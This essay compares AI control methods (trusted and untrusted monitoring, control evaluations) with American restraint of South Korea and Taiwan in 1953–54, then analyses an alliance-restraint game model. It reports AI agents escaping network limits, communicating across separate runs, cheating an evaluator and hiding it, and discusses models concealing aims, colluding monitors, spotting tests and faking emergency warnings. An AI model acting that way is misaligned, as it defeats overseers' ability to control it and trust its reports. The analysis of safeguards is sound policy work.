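# AI control protocols compared with the restraint of allies, and how they would hold in war

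## The AI system, the three safeguards and the wartime question

AI control is the part of AI safety concerned with getting useful work from an AI system that may be working against the people who use it. Suppose a government has been fighting a war for a year and is not winning. A company offers it an AI model that can draft operational plans, search the enemy's computer networks for weaknesses and write the code to exploit them. The government's technical staff suspect that the model is misaligned, which means roughly that it has aims of its own. In trials it sometimes did things nobody had asked for and left them out of its reports. The staff cannot prove that this was more than error. They also think the enemy is probably already using a similar model. Ministers have to decide whether to accept the offer, and on what terms.

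AI researchers have developed safeguards that let people use a model without having to trust it, including trusted monitoring, untrusted monitoring and control evaluations. States have long had to restrain allies they both needed and feared, often in wartime or under the threat of war. The AI safeguards would have to withstand the same pressure for speed and capability.

### Misalignment, and why a government might accept help it distrusts

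A model is misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Its "aims" here are the outcomes that its behaviour consistently favours, whether or not it has experiences or wishes in the human sense.

The trouble starts in training. Developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding outputs they like, rather than writing it out line by line, and the reward can be a poor stand-in for what they wanted. If staff officers rate a model's plans, training will favour plans the officers approve of, which are not always the plans that work. A model can also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its behaviour had looked perfect while the tests resembled its training, and a war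 would put a planning model into many situations that its training never covered.

Misalignment of this kind may not be visible. If training penalises a behaviour whenever evaluators see it, the model may stop the behaviour entirely or only where evaluators are likely to look. These outcomes are hard to tell apart from outside, so the technical staff in the example can report only a suspicion.

Even so, ministers might reasonably say yes. A misaligned model could still do good work on most tasks, since most would give it no occasion to do anything else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so an enemy without a leading AI company would not be far behind.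 It also reports that new models had abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. A government that turned down such help could expect its enemy to use similar models against it.

Whether to accept the model's help and whether to safeguard it are separate decisions, as simple arithmetic shows. Let *B* be the benefit of the help, *L* the loss if the model works against the government in some serious way, and *p* the chance that it does. Unguarded help is worth taking when *B* is greater than *pL*. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance from *p* to *q*, and its drawbacks in delay, expense and lost usefulness total *c*. The safeguard is worth having when (*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than *c*. If the loss would be 100 units and the safeguard cuts the chance from 10 per cent to 4, it reduces the average loss by 6 units, and the government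 should keep it as long as its drawbacks total less than 6.

The second condition no longer contains *B*, so the value of the help, however great, does not justify loosening the safeguard. Loosening here means weakening, suspending or bypassing it to gain speed or capability. Only the loss caused by the safeguard itself can justify that, and war tends to increase this loss because delay becomes more dangerous. The weak part of the calculation is *p*, because nobody in the example knows it and the people who most want the help have a motive to guess low.

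### The three safeguards

All three safeguards are based on a distinction between untrusted and trusted models. An untrusted model is an AI system that is capable enough to do serious harm and whose aims its users cannot verify. A trusted model is usually weaker, and its users are confident that it is not working against them. The model offered to the government is untrusted.

In **trusted monitoring**, a weaker, trusted model and human reviewers check what the untrusted model does, so that someone can stop a harmful act before it takes effect. This relies on the weaker model being trustworthy and able to recognise harm in a stronger model's work. It takes up reviewers' time and delays whatever the monitor flags, and some good work is lost because neither the monitor nor the reviewers can understand it.

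**Untrusted monitoring** has one untrusted model check another, or a copy of itself, when the work is too difficult for any trusted model to judge. The method includes measures against collusion, in which the monitor and the model it checks cooperate to deceive those who rely on the monitor, and it assumes that these measures work. It requires running a second capable model, plus the human effort that the measures involve.

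A **control evaluation** tests whether the safeguards would hold against a hostile model. A red team, a group whose job is to attack its own side's defences, plays the model. The result is useful only if the red team is about as resourceful as the model would be and the test resembles real use. The evaluation takes skilled people's time before the model has done any useful work, and it may show that the government should wait before using the model.

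These methods are still being researched. Casper and Mindermann's list of open research frontiers includes having humans and "relatively trusted weaker systems" together monitor smarter, untrusted systems. They note that developers already delegate much of their internal safety oversight to AI systems, and they call it a core gap that nobody has verified the alignment of those systems. Human review is also limited, because people tend to trust automated output too much and some decisions come too fast for them.

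### Capability and oversight in late 2026

The model in the example is close to existing systems. Developers now sell agents, which plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on their surroundings with little or no human oversight. In a news story on the first findings of a United Nations scientific panel, Le Poidevin reported that the complexity of the tasks AI systems can manage is doubling every four to seven months, which brings work that takes people days or weeks within reach. Casper and Mindermann wrote that some developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of risk from their own models in cyber operations, a category that covers automating an attack from beginning to end.

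Evidence that AI agents can act against their developers' intentions now also comes from outside the laboratory. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body established by the UN General Assembly, describes incidents at OpenAI in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July 2026, agents in the company's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

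In the press release for that brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions under which, as researchers had long warned, people could lose control of an AI system: its goal is misaligned, it is able to pursue that goal, and its environment leaves it room to do so. All three were present in this case. A government at war that gave a suspect model access to its networks and plans would itself be supplying that environment.

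The incident supports only limited conclusions. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, by which it meant that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt a system that acts on its own. The most immediate lesson it drew was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It also raised a graver concern, that current training methods can produce agents that take up their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel left open whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand them and plan around them.

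Developers' own assessments, published in system cards that report a company's tests of a new model, are somewhat more reassuring. In April 2026 Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin", but also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model may misbehave less often but do more damage when it does.

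In June Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, as "very low". The system card's summary originally gave the rating as "low", but the company corrected it to match the detailed section. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same rating but put the risk higher than for earlier Sonnet models. These are a developer's ratings of its own products, and a ministry should hesitate to apply them to a war. The risk depends on what a model can access as well as how likely it is to misbehave, and a war cabinet might give it broad access.

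Outside bodies are less confident in the methods behind such ratings. Casper and Mindermann described monitors as imperfect and vulnerable to deliberate attack. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so reading it is not a fully reliable check. Techniques that would put a numerical bound on the chance of dangerous behaviour, as engineers do for jet engines, cannot yet give strong assurance about the most capable systems. Models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy.

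The UN panel's preliminary report found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, judged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems.

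The model in the example may be safe, but the ministers could not settle the question by asking the company for its test results or commissioning a few more weeks of tests. They would have to decide on the terms of use while still in doubt.

### What makes a restraint institutional

A technically sound safeguard can still be easy to remove. If an operator can turn off the monitor from a settings menu, they will do so the first night it is slow and they are frightened. A restraint is institutional, as the term is used here, when people have set it in advance, assigned it to named people and made it hard to remove.

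The government in the example might adopt a rule that no cyber operation written by the model goes ahead until two officers in specified posts have signed for it. Ministers would write the rule before the first operation, so that the people under the most pressure do not also set the standard. The signatures matter because an officer who objects has to refuse in person, and one who agrees has to answer for it later. The commander whom the rule slows down could not remove it by order alone. Removal might also require the consent of a second ministry or notice to a parliamentary committee. Any such rule can be removed, and one that nobody could ever lift might itself be dangerous, but making removal difficult gives people time to object and leaves a record of who did it.

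Trusted monitoring, untrusted monitoring and control evaluations are techniques that a government's technical staff could use informally, without any institutional rule requiring them. There is some reason to think that AI safeguards now fail most often for institutional reasons. Casper and Mindermann wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for using them. The overlooked security practices in the OpenAI case fit that description. Both pieces of evidence concern companies in peacetime, however. An army has habits of command that a software company lacks, and these could help enforce a rule or make it easier for one senior officer to set it aside.

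### The comparison and its weak point

Alliance restraint is an effort by one ally to stop another from carrying out a military policy. States have tried it with money, arms, promises and command arrangements. The government's problem is fairly similar. The stronger or more cautious party needs its partner but fears the same capability that makes the partner useful, and a common enemy limits how hard it can press. It must also maintain the restraint when its own generals want more freedom. Diplomatic history has many such cases with known outcomes, but nobody has yet seen how AI safeguards hold up in a long war.

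The obvious objection is that an ally bargains openly, while a model may hide its aims. A restraining state can usually work out what its ally wants, and then offer or withhold it, because the ally makes demands, its ministers give speeches, its army moves where others can see it, and it has decades of past conduct to judge by. A model's account of its own intentions is itself in doubt. *AI Deception*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, defines deception as a system's misleading people or other systems about what it knows, intends or can do, as distinct from making an ordinary mistake. The board found evidence of such behaviour in widely used systems and warned that the tools for detecting and controlling it were not keeping pace.

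Allies also deceive one another, so the difference is one of degree, though a large one. How much it weakens the comparison depends on the kind of restraint. A threat to cut off aid works only if the partner wants the aid, so whoever makes the threat must know something about the partner's aims, but keeping the partner's ammunition in one's own depots works whatever the partner wants. A government can similarly restrict a model by limiting which networks it can reach and which actions it can take without signed approval. The model's hidden aims matter again when the government tests whether those limits hold, because a model that recognises the test may behave well until it ends.

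## How one ally restrains another: South Korea and Taiwan, 1953 to 1954

After an armistice stopped the Korean War in July 1953, the United States used both kinds of restraint on South Korea by offering President Syngman Rhee aid that it could withhold and rationing his army's ammunition. In late 1954 it put limits on the Chinese Nationalist government in Taiwan, which hoped to win back the mainland it had lost to the Communists in 1949. American officials recorded what they feared, what they tried and how well they thought it was working, and many of those records are now public.

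### Restraint, deterrence and trust

An alliance, in the strict sense, is a treaty that binds independent states to help each other with armed force in stated circumstances. The historian Paul Schroeder started from this definition in *Alliances, 1815–1945: Weapons of Power and Tools of Management* (2004, first published 1976). He argued that states have used alliances both to gain strength against an enemy and to manage their partners.

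In his doctoral thesis, *Leashes or lemmings* (2002), the political scientist Jeremy Pressman counted only diplomatic efforts as alliance restraint. He included efforts to end a policy already under way and efforts that an ally merely anticipates. A state may give up a plan because it expects its ally to object. Such restraint leaves little trace, so open quarrels are probably overrepresented among the known cases. Pressman also concluded that some states form alliances specifically to restrain the new partner.

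Restraining an ally differs from deterring an enemy because a state relies on its ally's strength but would be glad to see its enemy weaker. If the United States had crippled the South Korean army to stop it from marching north, American troops would have had to hold more of the armistice line. Carrying out a threat against an ally also harms the state that made it, and the ally usually knows this.

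Restraint also differs from trust, which means leaving a decision to the ally and expecting to be satisfied with the result. A state can trust an ally in one matter and restrain it in another. American commanders relied on South Korean divisions to hold the eastern part of the front, while the US government doubted that Rhee would refrain from attacking the North.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder named two fears that a state has about its ally. It fears entrapment, in which the ally draws it into a war it did not want, and abandonment, in which the ally withholds support when the state needs it. Snyder argued that a remedy for one tends to worsen the other. A state that keeps its distance to avoid entrapment gives its ally reason to fear abandonment, while reassuring the ally may embolden it. Entrapment has a fairly direct counterpart with AI. If a model's cyber attack went further than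 ministers had authorised, the enemy would still hold the government responsible and might retaliate.

### When restraint succeeds

Being stronger than an ally is not enough to restrain it. In his thesis, Pressman attributed successful restraint to capabilities, interests and communication, much as deterrence theorists do, and tested the idea on British and American decisions over Iran in 1951, Indochina in 1954 and Suez in 1956. In *Warring Friends* (Pressman 2012, first published in 2008), he put more weight on whether the stronger ally uses its power.

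Four things affect whether the stronger ally restrains its partner. The stronger ally's leaders need to be united, because otherwise the partner can appeal to another leader when one refuses. A partner that deceives its ally about its plans may leave no time to stop them. The leaders are also less likely to press hard if they have a policy substitute, another way to protect the interest at stake. Finally, stopping the partner has to rank high among their security priorities, or they will save their influence for something else.

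With an AI model, deception is the hardest of these to deal with, for the same reasons that the model's aims are hard to verify. The other three concern the people doing the restraining. A war cabinet divided over whether a model is dangerous would have trouble limiting it, however good the monitoring.

### An army with supplies for three days

Rhee wanted to unify Korea under his own government and saw the armistice as an obstacle. In October 1953, American intelligence agencies assessed his options in the State Department's *Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action of the Republic of Korea*. His army had about 580,000 men in 17 infantry divisions and supporting units, but was short of artillery, vehicles and trained specialists. It depended almost completely on supplies from the United Nations Command, the American-led force that had fought on South Korea's side. The analysts thought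 the army could keep up an all-out attack for about three days, or somewhat longer if it seized the UN Command's depots.

Three days of fighting would not unify Korea, but it might restart the war and draw the Americans in. The analysts thought Rhee's decision would depend mainly on whether he expected to involve them. They believed he was then convinced that the United States could not stop him from attacking and probably could not stay out afterwards. If he still thought so when he had to decide, he would probably attack, and even a slight chance of American involvement might be enough to persuade him. He would hold back if he became convinced that the Americans would stay out.

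The UN Command also had operational control of the South Korean army's combat units, meaning it had authority to direct them in the field. The analysts judged that Rhee still had effective control of the armed forces. He could dismiss or arrest generals who disobeyed him, and he had set up a military police command, with wide powers over soldiers and civilians, that let him bypass the UN Command's channels. The analysts were less sure how his generals would behave in a crisis, because American officers had trained and directed them since 1946 and Rhee had never fully tested his hold over them.

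### Four warnings and a missing promise

President Dwight Eisenhower approved a policy to deal with this on 20 November 1953. It was called NSC 170/1, after the National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and military policy. As Lay set it out in *U.S. Objectives and Courses of Action in Korea*, American officials were to give Rhee four warnings about what would follow if South Korea attacked on its own:

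- The UN Command's forces would give the attack no support, direct or indirect.
- The United States would supply nothing for it.
- All American economic aid would end at once.
- The UN commander would do whatever was needed to keep his own forces safe and out of the fighting.

The second and third warnings threatened supplies and money that Rhee wanted. The fourth probably mattered most to him, because he hoped to pull the Americans in. If he asked whether UN forces might leave Korea altogether, officials were to answer that the UN Command would decide solely in its own interest, without consulting him.

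If the warnings failed, the policy was that the United States would stop all aid, tell the Communists that the UN Command still stood by the armistice, and take whatever military measures seemed feasible to block the South Korean offensive. A secret annex dealt with preparations for that case. Blocking an ally's army by force goes well beyond the diplomatic effort in Pressman's definition.

Vice-President Richard Nixon had told Rhee in person earlier that month that the United States would not support an attack. Eisenhower repeated this when Rhee came to Washington in July 1954. General John Hull, the UN commander, and General Maxwell Taylor, who commanded the American army in Korea, gave the same message to senior South Korean generals, whose cooperation Rhee would need to attack.

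Washington also wanted a written promise, but Rhee never gave one. Robert Bowie, who ran policy planning at the State Department, described the attempt in *Proposed reply by the President to President Rhee* (1953). In a letter delivered by Nixon, Eisenhower had told Rhee that he could not recommend the new defence treaty to the Senate if he thought Rhee might restart the war once the treaty was in force. Rhee's answer was warm but vague. He said he would cooperate as long as the United States meant to unify Korea, but if the worst came to the worst he would feel compelled to act alone, and would inform Eisenhower first.

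Bowie saw three options. Silence might look like a retreat. A second demand would force Rhee to back down publicly from a position he had advertised for months, and he would probably refuse, leaving the two governments deadlocked. Bowie therefore advised Eisenhower to treat the letter, together with Rhee's conversations with Nixon, as a satisfactory assurance. He admitted that this meant building "somewhat on what Rhee actually said". Eisenhower sent a reply to that effect on 2 January 1954, and the Senate approved the treaty later that month by 81 votes to 6.

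On 11 March, about ten weeks after the assurance, Rhee wrote to Eisenhower that South Korea might act alone after all. The United States responded by holding back the exchange of documents that would bring the treaty into force, according to the State Department's *Progress Report on NSC 170/1, "U.S. Objectives and Courses of Action in Korea"*, the first review of the policy. The report still concluded that an attack had become less likely since the armistice.

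Rhee then used the delay to his own advantage. When the Americans were ready to complete the exchange in May, South Korea declined. In July, a working group reported in the CIA's *NSC 170/1* (1954) that Rhee wanted two amendments first. One would have committed the United States to help drive the Chinese out of North Korea, and the second would have required both sides' consent to end the treaty. The group saw no reason to press him. Withholding a benefit gives one ally little leverage if the other can also wait.

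Bowie valued the promise mainly because it gave Eisenhower something to tell Congress, and he did not rely on it to restrain Rhee. For that, he wanted Rhee to keep believing that the United States was both determined and able to stay out of any war Rhee started, and he recommended moving American forces to make this true. Ministers who reported a model's own assurances to a parliament would be using those assurances in much the same way, and would need a safeguard that did not depend on them.

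### The Agreed Minute

After nearly four months of negotiation, the two governments settled on the Agreed Minute of 17 November 1954, a short statement of what each intended to do. Yungblud and Sadakov (2021), in *Inclusion of the Republic of Korea in the US Defense Perimeter*, a history of the talks, recount that Eisenhower told his press secretary beforehand, "I don't know whether we'll be able to hold him in line indefinitely." During his visit to Washington, Rhee called on Congress to support a new war that would begin with China. The speech was poorly received and weakened his position.

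Back in Seoul, Rhee delayed signing the Minute. Officials and newspapers attacked American policy, and the government stopped advancing local currency to American forces because of a dispute over the exchange rate. On 22 October he sent back a rewritten Minute under which the United States would support unification "even by force". Eight days later his prime minister, Pyun Yong Tae, reduced the demands to two wording changes.

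On 8 November the American generals, the ambassador and the aid coordinator met in Tokyo and drew up four stages of pressure. The mildest would cut deliveries of strategic goods and slow the aid programmes. Later stages included contacting Rhee's political opponents and pulling out American specialists, and the last was to withdraw American military advisers. They recommended starting the first stage immediately. Six days later Pyun confirmed that only the two points of wording remained, and the two sides quickly settled them.

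South Korea had narrowed its demands before the meeting, and the plan had had little time to take effect, so the plan probably deserves little credit. The American ambassador, Ellis Briggs, offered other reasons. Rhee wanted American support at the UN General Assembly and a diplomatic success to show his parliament before it voted on changes to the constitution. Briggs also thought that Rhee had at last met American officials who would not give in. The aid year was more than a third over, and Briggs had orders to point out that the delay was costing South Korea millions of dollars.

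Much of the quarrel with Rhee was about money and Japan, which makes it hard to isolate the effort to restrain him. In *Friends Against Friends* (2025), a dissertation on the Suez and Iraq crises, James Kwoun argued that a state's treatment of an ally in a crisis may stem from earlier, separate disputes. Some of Rhee's resistance was likewise ordinary bargaining over exchange rates and where the aid money would be spent, and did not necessarily mean that he planned to attack.

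Under the Minute, South Korea would receive up to $700 million in economic and military aid in the fiscal year to June 1955, more than $100 million above the earlier plan. The United States would help support armed forces of up to 720,000 people. In return, South Korea would carry out economic measures and leave its forces under the UN Command's operational control while that command was responsible for defending the country, unless both sides agreed to a change.

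Part of what the United States offered in return for restraint therefore strengthened the army it wanted to restrain, but it kept some control over the new equipment. The September draft, in the State Department's *The Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* (1954), provided for the loan of naval vessels, which Washington could reclaim at any time within five years if it decided that they no longer served both countries' interests. Under an accompanying letter, the United States kept title to the South Korean army's artillery. The UN commander would decide when South Korean pilots were ready for jets. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be network access through credentials that expire or that the government can revoke, so that the model can do more while the government keeps control of the access.

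Rhee obtained two changes to the wording. The draft had committed the United States to use force after an unprovoked attack on South Korea "in violation of the armistice", and the final text dropped that phrase. It still required the attack to be unprovoked, so a war started by Rhee would presumably not have counted. The final text also left out a clause on unifying Korea "by all peaceful means". The Americans restated that position in a separate note, and South Korea confirmed that it understood.

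The clause on operational control gave Washington much of what it had wanted from a written promise. Officials said so themselves in the second review of the policy, which Staats passed on in *Progress Report on NSC 170/1 Korea* in December 1954, and the claim is reasonable. A promise not to attack would have concerned Rhee's intentions, whereas the Minute settled who gave the orders. To attack, he would have had to withdraw his divisions from the UN commander's control, which the Americans would probably have noticed. The July working group had considered what would happen if Rhee withdrew his forces without attacking. The commander would move American and other UN troops to the rear, and might tell South Korea that he could support its army only while he commanded it.

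The arrangement was also institutional, since changing it required the agreement of both governments, and it outlasted everyone who negotiated it. In 2019, an American commander would still have taken operational control if war resumed, and the Carnegie Endowment (2019) described the arrangement as a major political issue in South Korea. Many South Koreans found it infantilising because it had begun with a perceived need to restrain their government. An ally can resent a restraint for decades and campaign to end it, so a lasting restraint creates political opposition that a limit on software might not.

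### Fewer divisions and looser supplies

While the United States was negotiating the Minute, it was giving up some of its means of restraining South Korea. It had already withdrawn two divisions from Korea, and during 1954 it began withdrawing four more and a regimental combat team. About two thirds of the other UN countries' forces were also leaving. By the end of the year, two American divisions and one understrength division from the other UN countries would remain.

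South Korean officials took this as abandonment, and there were public demonstrations against it. For Washington it lowered the risk of entrapment, because fewer Americans would be exposed to the fighting if a new war began.

The withdrawals also weakened American control over South Korea's military supplies. In *Matters of Concern to the Far East Command with Respect to Korea*, Hull (1954) explained that as American units left, South Korea's forces had to take over more of their own supply, which made them more capable of attacking. The second review also concluded that it was no longer practical to restrict ammunition and other material "so drastically as in the past". According to Yungblud and Sadakov, American officials had estimated in June 1954 that South Korea could keep up about a week of active fighting. The earlier estimate was three days. The two figures may not measure quite the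 same thing, but they are consistent with South Korea's growing ability to fight on its own.

Washington's restraint on Rhee weakened as a side effect of a troop withdrawal that Washington wanted for other reasons, not because anyone had decided he deserved more freedom to act. A safeguard on an AI model could weaken in the same way, without anyone proposing to loosen it, if a ministry moved its reviewers to more urgent work and let the model handle its own requests for access.

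In September, Hull thought that an attack, if it came, would most likely come within a month, before the withdrawals were complete and while there were still large American forces to draw into the fighting. He no longer expected a full offensive. Senior South Korean generals had earlier persuaded Rhee that one would fail. Hull thought Rhee was more likely to plan a small clash or a staged incident that put the blame on the Communists.

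The South Korean staff was drawing up plans for an attack on Rhee's orders. Hull told Washington in a telegram that this was "not particularly disturbing" as long as the senior commanders did not think the plans would work (Hull, 1954, *The Commander in Chief, Far East (Hull) to the Chief of Staff*). He and Taylor told those commanders that the United States would not support an attack and that no faked incident would deceive it. There was some reason to think the generals would listen. In April, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told the National Security Council that he understood Rhee's own military had recently rebuffed him on the issue (State Department, 1954, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 192d Meeting of the National Security Council*).

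By December, officials thought a South Korean attack unlikely, even though South Korea was better able to launch one. They pointed to the Minute, the economic programme, the clause on operational control and a decline in South Korean support for unification by force. They also noted that American troops were now less likely to become involved against their will. The withdrawals, a policy substitute in Pressman's terms, had therefore reduced the American ability to stop an attack but also removed much of Rhee's reason for making one.

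Rhee did not attack, but this is weaker evidence that the restraint worked than it seems. The intelligence agencies had predicted in 1953 that he would keep threatening war to bargain, and some of his threats may have been only that. It is also hard to tell which measure mattered. Rationing cannot have been the only thing holding him back, because the calm continued after supply limits loosened. The warnings, the money, the generals' doubts and the withdrawals all happened together, and the documents are not enough to rank their effects confidently.

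The officials at least kept their policy under review. Hull asked for a change to his orders because he no longer had the forces to carry them out, and the December report called NSC 170/1 partly obsolete. By March 1955 the Council had a draft to replace it, as the State Department's *Note by the Executive Secretary to the National Security Council* (1955) records.

### Taiwan and the emergency exception

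In the same weeks Dulles was negotiating a defence treaty with George Yeh, foreign minister of the Republic of China, the Nationalist government in Taiwan. The United States made separate treaties with its Asian allies rather than one joint pact. The Taiwan treaty obliged it to respond to an attack on Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands. The Nationalists also held smaller islands just off the mainland, from which they could easily provoke the Communists, and Dulles wanted to limit such provocations.

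The two sides put the limit in an exchange of notes to accompany the treaty, and agreed on a draft orally on 19 November 1954. Dulles cabled the text in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China* (1954). The draft made any use of force from Taiwan or the Nationalists' other territory "a matter of joint agreement", except for emergency action that was "clearly an exercise of the inherent right of self-defense". It also barred either side from removing jointly built forces from Taiwan and the Pescadores without mutual agreement if this would substantially weaken the islands' defence.

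The Nationalists accepted in writing the kind of limit that Rhee had refused. One reason may be that the wording also required the United States, on paper, to get agreement before using force from Taiwan. Dulles thought this reciprocity should make the Nationalists welcome publicity for the note. Bowie had worried that Rhee would lose face if he gave way under obvious pressure, and a mutual promise is easier to defend at home.

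How much the limit restrained the Nationalists depended on how far the exception for self-defence reached. If Communist troops landed on one of the offshore islands, the garrison could plainly shoot back without consulting Washington. A Nationalist landing on the mainland to support a revolt would plainly need American agreement. Other cases were harder. The Nationalists might want to bomb boats gathering in a mainland harbour before they sailed, or hit an airfield from which the enemy had attacked the day before. A government that expected an invasion could regard either as self-defence.

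The exception was also broad. The note recognised the Nationalists' right of self-defence in all territory they held "now and hereafter", which would have included any land they later captured. It set no limit on the size or length of an emergency action, and did not require them to report it.

It also named no one to judge the emergency. "Clearly" implies a standard that an outsider could apply, but in a real emergency the Nationalist commander or his government would judge first. Washington could judge only afterwards, by deciding whether to help. That gave the Nationalists some reason to be careful, since they might have to fight alone. This risk would have restrained them less if the Communists had answered a strike from the offshore islands by attacking Taiwan itself, because the treaty would then have obliged the United States to respond. By that point, it would have been too late for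 a finding that the first strike had not really been self-defence to be much use.

Dulles gave Eisenhower a firmer account than the text supports. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President*, a short report on the initialling, Dulles (1954) wrote that the Nationalists would not use force without American agreement and would not be able to involve the United States in a war with Communist China. He left out the emergency exception. He also described the limit on moving forces as a ban on transferring equipment from Taiwan to the offshore islands without American agreement, although the note restricted only transfers large enough to weaken Taiwan substantially. Brief summaries must omit things, but a president who read only this one would have thought the restraint tighter than it was.

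The American military had little chance to correct the impression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff found the treaty and the note acceptable and suggested one change to the treaty. The State Department's *Mutual Defense Treaty Between the United States and the Republic of China* (1954) records that their comments reached Dulles after he had signed the treaty on 2 December. Dulles replied that he had understood that the Defense Department had informally cleared the text.

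Any government that required signatures before a model's cyber operations would probably want a similar exception, because a real attack might leave no time to find the second officer. The Taiwan note suggests that the exception should specify who declares the emergency, how far the action may go, how long it may last and who must be told afterwards. With AI, who declares the emergency matters most, because a model that supplies the warning of an attack can in effect grant itself the exception. A false warning would then serve the same purpose as the staged incident that Hull feared. A declaration should therefore require evidence from a source other than the model.

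### The means of restraint and their AI counterparts

The United States used five main means of restraint in the two cases. Control of supplies, command of forces and the requirement of American consent limit what the partner can do, and each has a rough counterpart among AI safeguards. Conditional aid and the threat to leave depend on what the partner wants, and they have no established counterpart. Training rewards a model, but it changes the model's tendencies rather than making an offer that the model can accept or refuse. A government can also switch a model off, which protects the government whatever the model's aims are. The prospect of being switched off would restrain the model beforehand only if it affected the model's choices, and the model might then learn to hide its conduct.

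| Means | How the United States used it | Nearest AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Rationed South Korea's ammunition and material; kept title to its artillery | Limits on the model's access to networks, credentials and computing power |
| Command | Kept South Korean forces under the UN Command's operational control | Trusted monitoring, if the monitor or its human reviewers can halt an action |
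| Consent | Required joint agreement before force was used from Nationalist territory, except in an emergency | Signed human approval before the model's action takes effect |
| Conditional aid | Tied up to $700 million to South Korea's undertakings in the Agreed Minute | None |
| Threat to leave | Warned Rhee that UN forces would stay out of a war he started and might leave Korea | None; shutdown removes the model but is not known to restrain it in advance |

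## Why a restrained partner obeys

Conditional aid and the threat to leave put pressure on South Korea because it depended on the United States. Political scientists often explain an ally's obedience by this kind of dependence, and some have tried to work out how much dependence restraint requires. Their models and statistics help to show whether a government could have similar leverage over an AI model, and whether that leverage would last in a war.

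### An ally's advice to concede

In *To Concede or to Resist?* (2014), Fang, Johnson and Leeds built a mathematical model of a crisis between a challenger, a target and the target's ally. The challenger demands part of something the target holds, such as a province. The ally advises the target to concede or to resist, and fights beside it only if the advice was to resist. The target then chooses whether to concede or resist.

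Its choice depends on six quantities:

- *x* is the share of the province that the challenger demands, from 0 to 1.
- *v* is the value of the whole province to the target.
- *p* is the target's chance of winning a war alone.
- *q* is its chance of winning with the ally's help, which is higher than *p*.
- *c* is the cost of the war to the target.
- *k* is the cost to the target of damaging the alliance by ignoring the ally's advice.

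Suppose the ally advises the target to concede. If the target obeys, it keeps (1 − *x*)*v*. If it resists, it fights alone and damages the alliance, so it can expect *pv* − *c* − *k*. It therefore concedes if *x* is at most (1 − *p*) + (*c* + *k*)/*v*.

If the ally advises resistance, fighting with its help is worth *qv* − *c*. Conceding is worth (1 − *x*)*v* − *k*, because it too goes against the ally's advice. The target resists when *x* exceeds (1 − *q*) + (*c* − *k*)/*v*. Between these two limits the target does whatever the ally advises, and outside them the advice makes no difference.

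Take a target with a 40 per cent chance of winning alone and a 70 per cent chance with help, so that *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.7. Let *c* = 0.1, *v* = 1 and *k* = 0.15. The ally's advice then matters for demands between 0.25 and 0.85, as these five cases illustrate:

| Demand *x* | If advised to concede: value of conceding / fighting alone | If advised to resist: value of conceding / fighting with help | Result |
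|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 / 0.15 | 0.65 / 0.60 | Concedes either way |
| 0.3 | 0.70 / 0.15 | 0.55 / 0.60 | Follows the advice |
| 0.5 | 0.50 / 0.15 | 0.35 / 0.60 | Follows the advice |
| 0.8 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.60 | Follows the advice |
| 0.9 | 0.10 / 0.15 | −0.05 / 0.60 | Resists either way |

If the target loses nothing by damaging the alliance, *k* is 0 and the range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.7. The target then obeys only to keep the ally's help in this war. If the demand were for 0.8 of the province, the target would get 0.3 by fighting alone and 0.2 by conceding, so it would ignore the advice and fight.

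The width of the range is (*q* − *p*) + 2*k*/*v*. The term *q* − *p* is what the ally adds to the target's chance of victory, and *k*/*v* is the target's loss from damaging the alliance, relative to the value of the province. This loss counts twice because it discourages the target from ignoring the ally's advice in either direction, by conceding or by fighting. If the ally adds nothing to the chance of victory and the target loses nothing by damaging the alliance, the ally has no influence.

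Restraint also weakens as the stakes rise. If the province were worth three times as much to the target and nothing else changed, the range would narrow to between about 0.28 and 0.68. A state that thinks its survival is in question will care less about annoying its ally.

Restraint can lead a partner to give up more territory. A challenger can demand up to 0.85 of the province without a war if it expects the ally to advise concession, but only 0.25 if it expects the ally to back resistance. An ally can also push a partner into fighting. At a demand of 0.3, a target that did not mind damaging the alliance would concede, but one that did mind, with *k* at 0.15, would fight if the ally told it to.

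### What the crisis data show

Fang and colleagues also found statistical support for their model. Allies seemed both to deter challengers and to restrain their own partners. The data covered militarised interstate disputes, a broad category of confrontations, many of which never become crises.

Hwang (2025), in *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, considered that test preliminary and looked at more serious crises. Hwang hypothesized that weaker states with a major-power ally are the most restrained, because the major power's protection is often vital to them and hard to replace. They usually have less to offer in return, so the major power can threaten sanctions or abandonment with less fear of retaliation.

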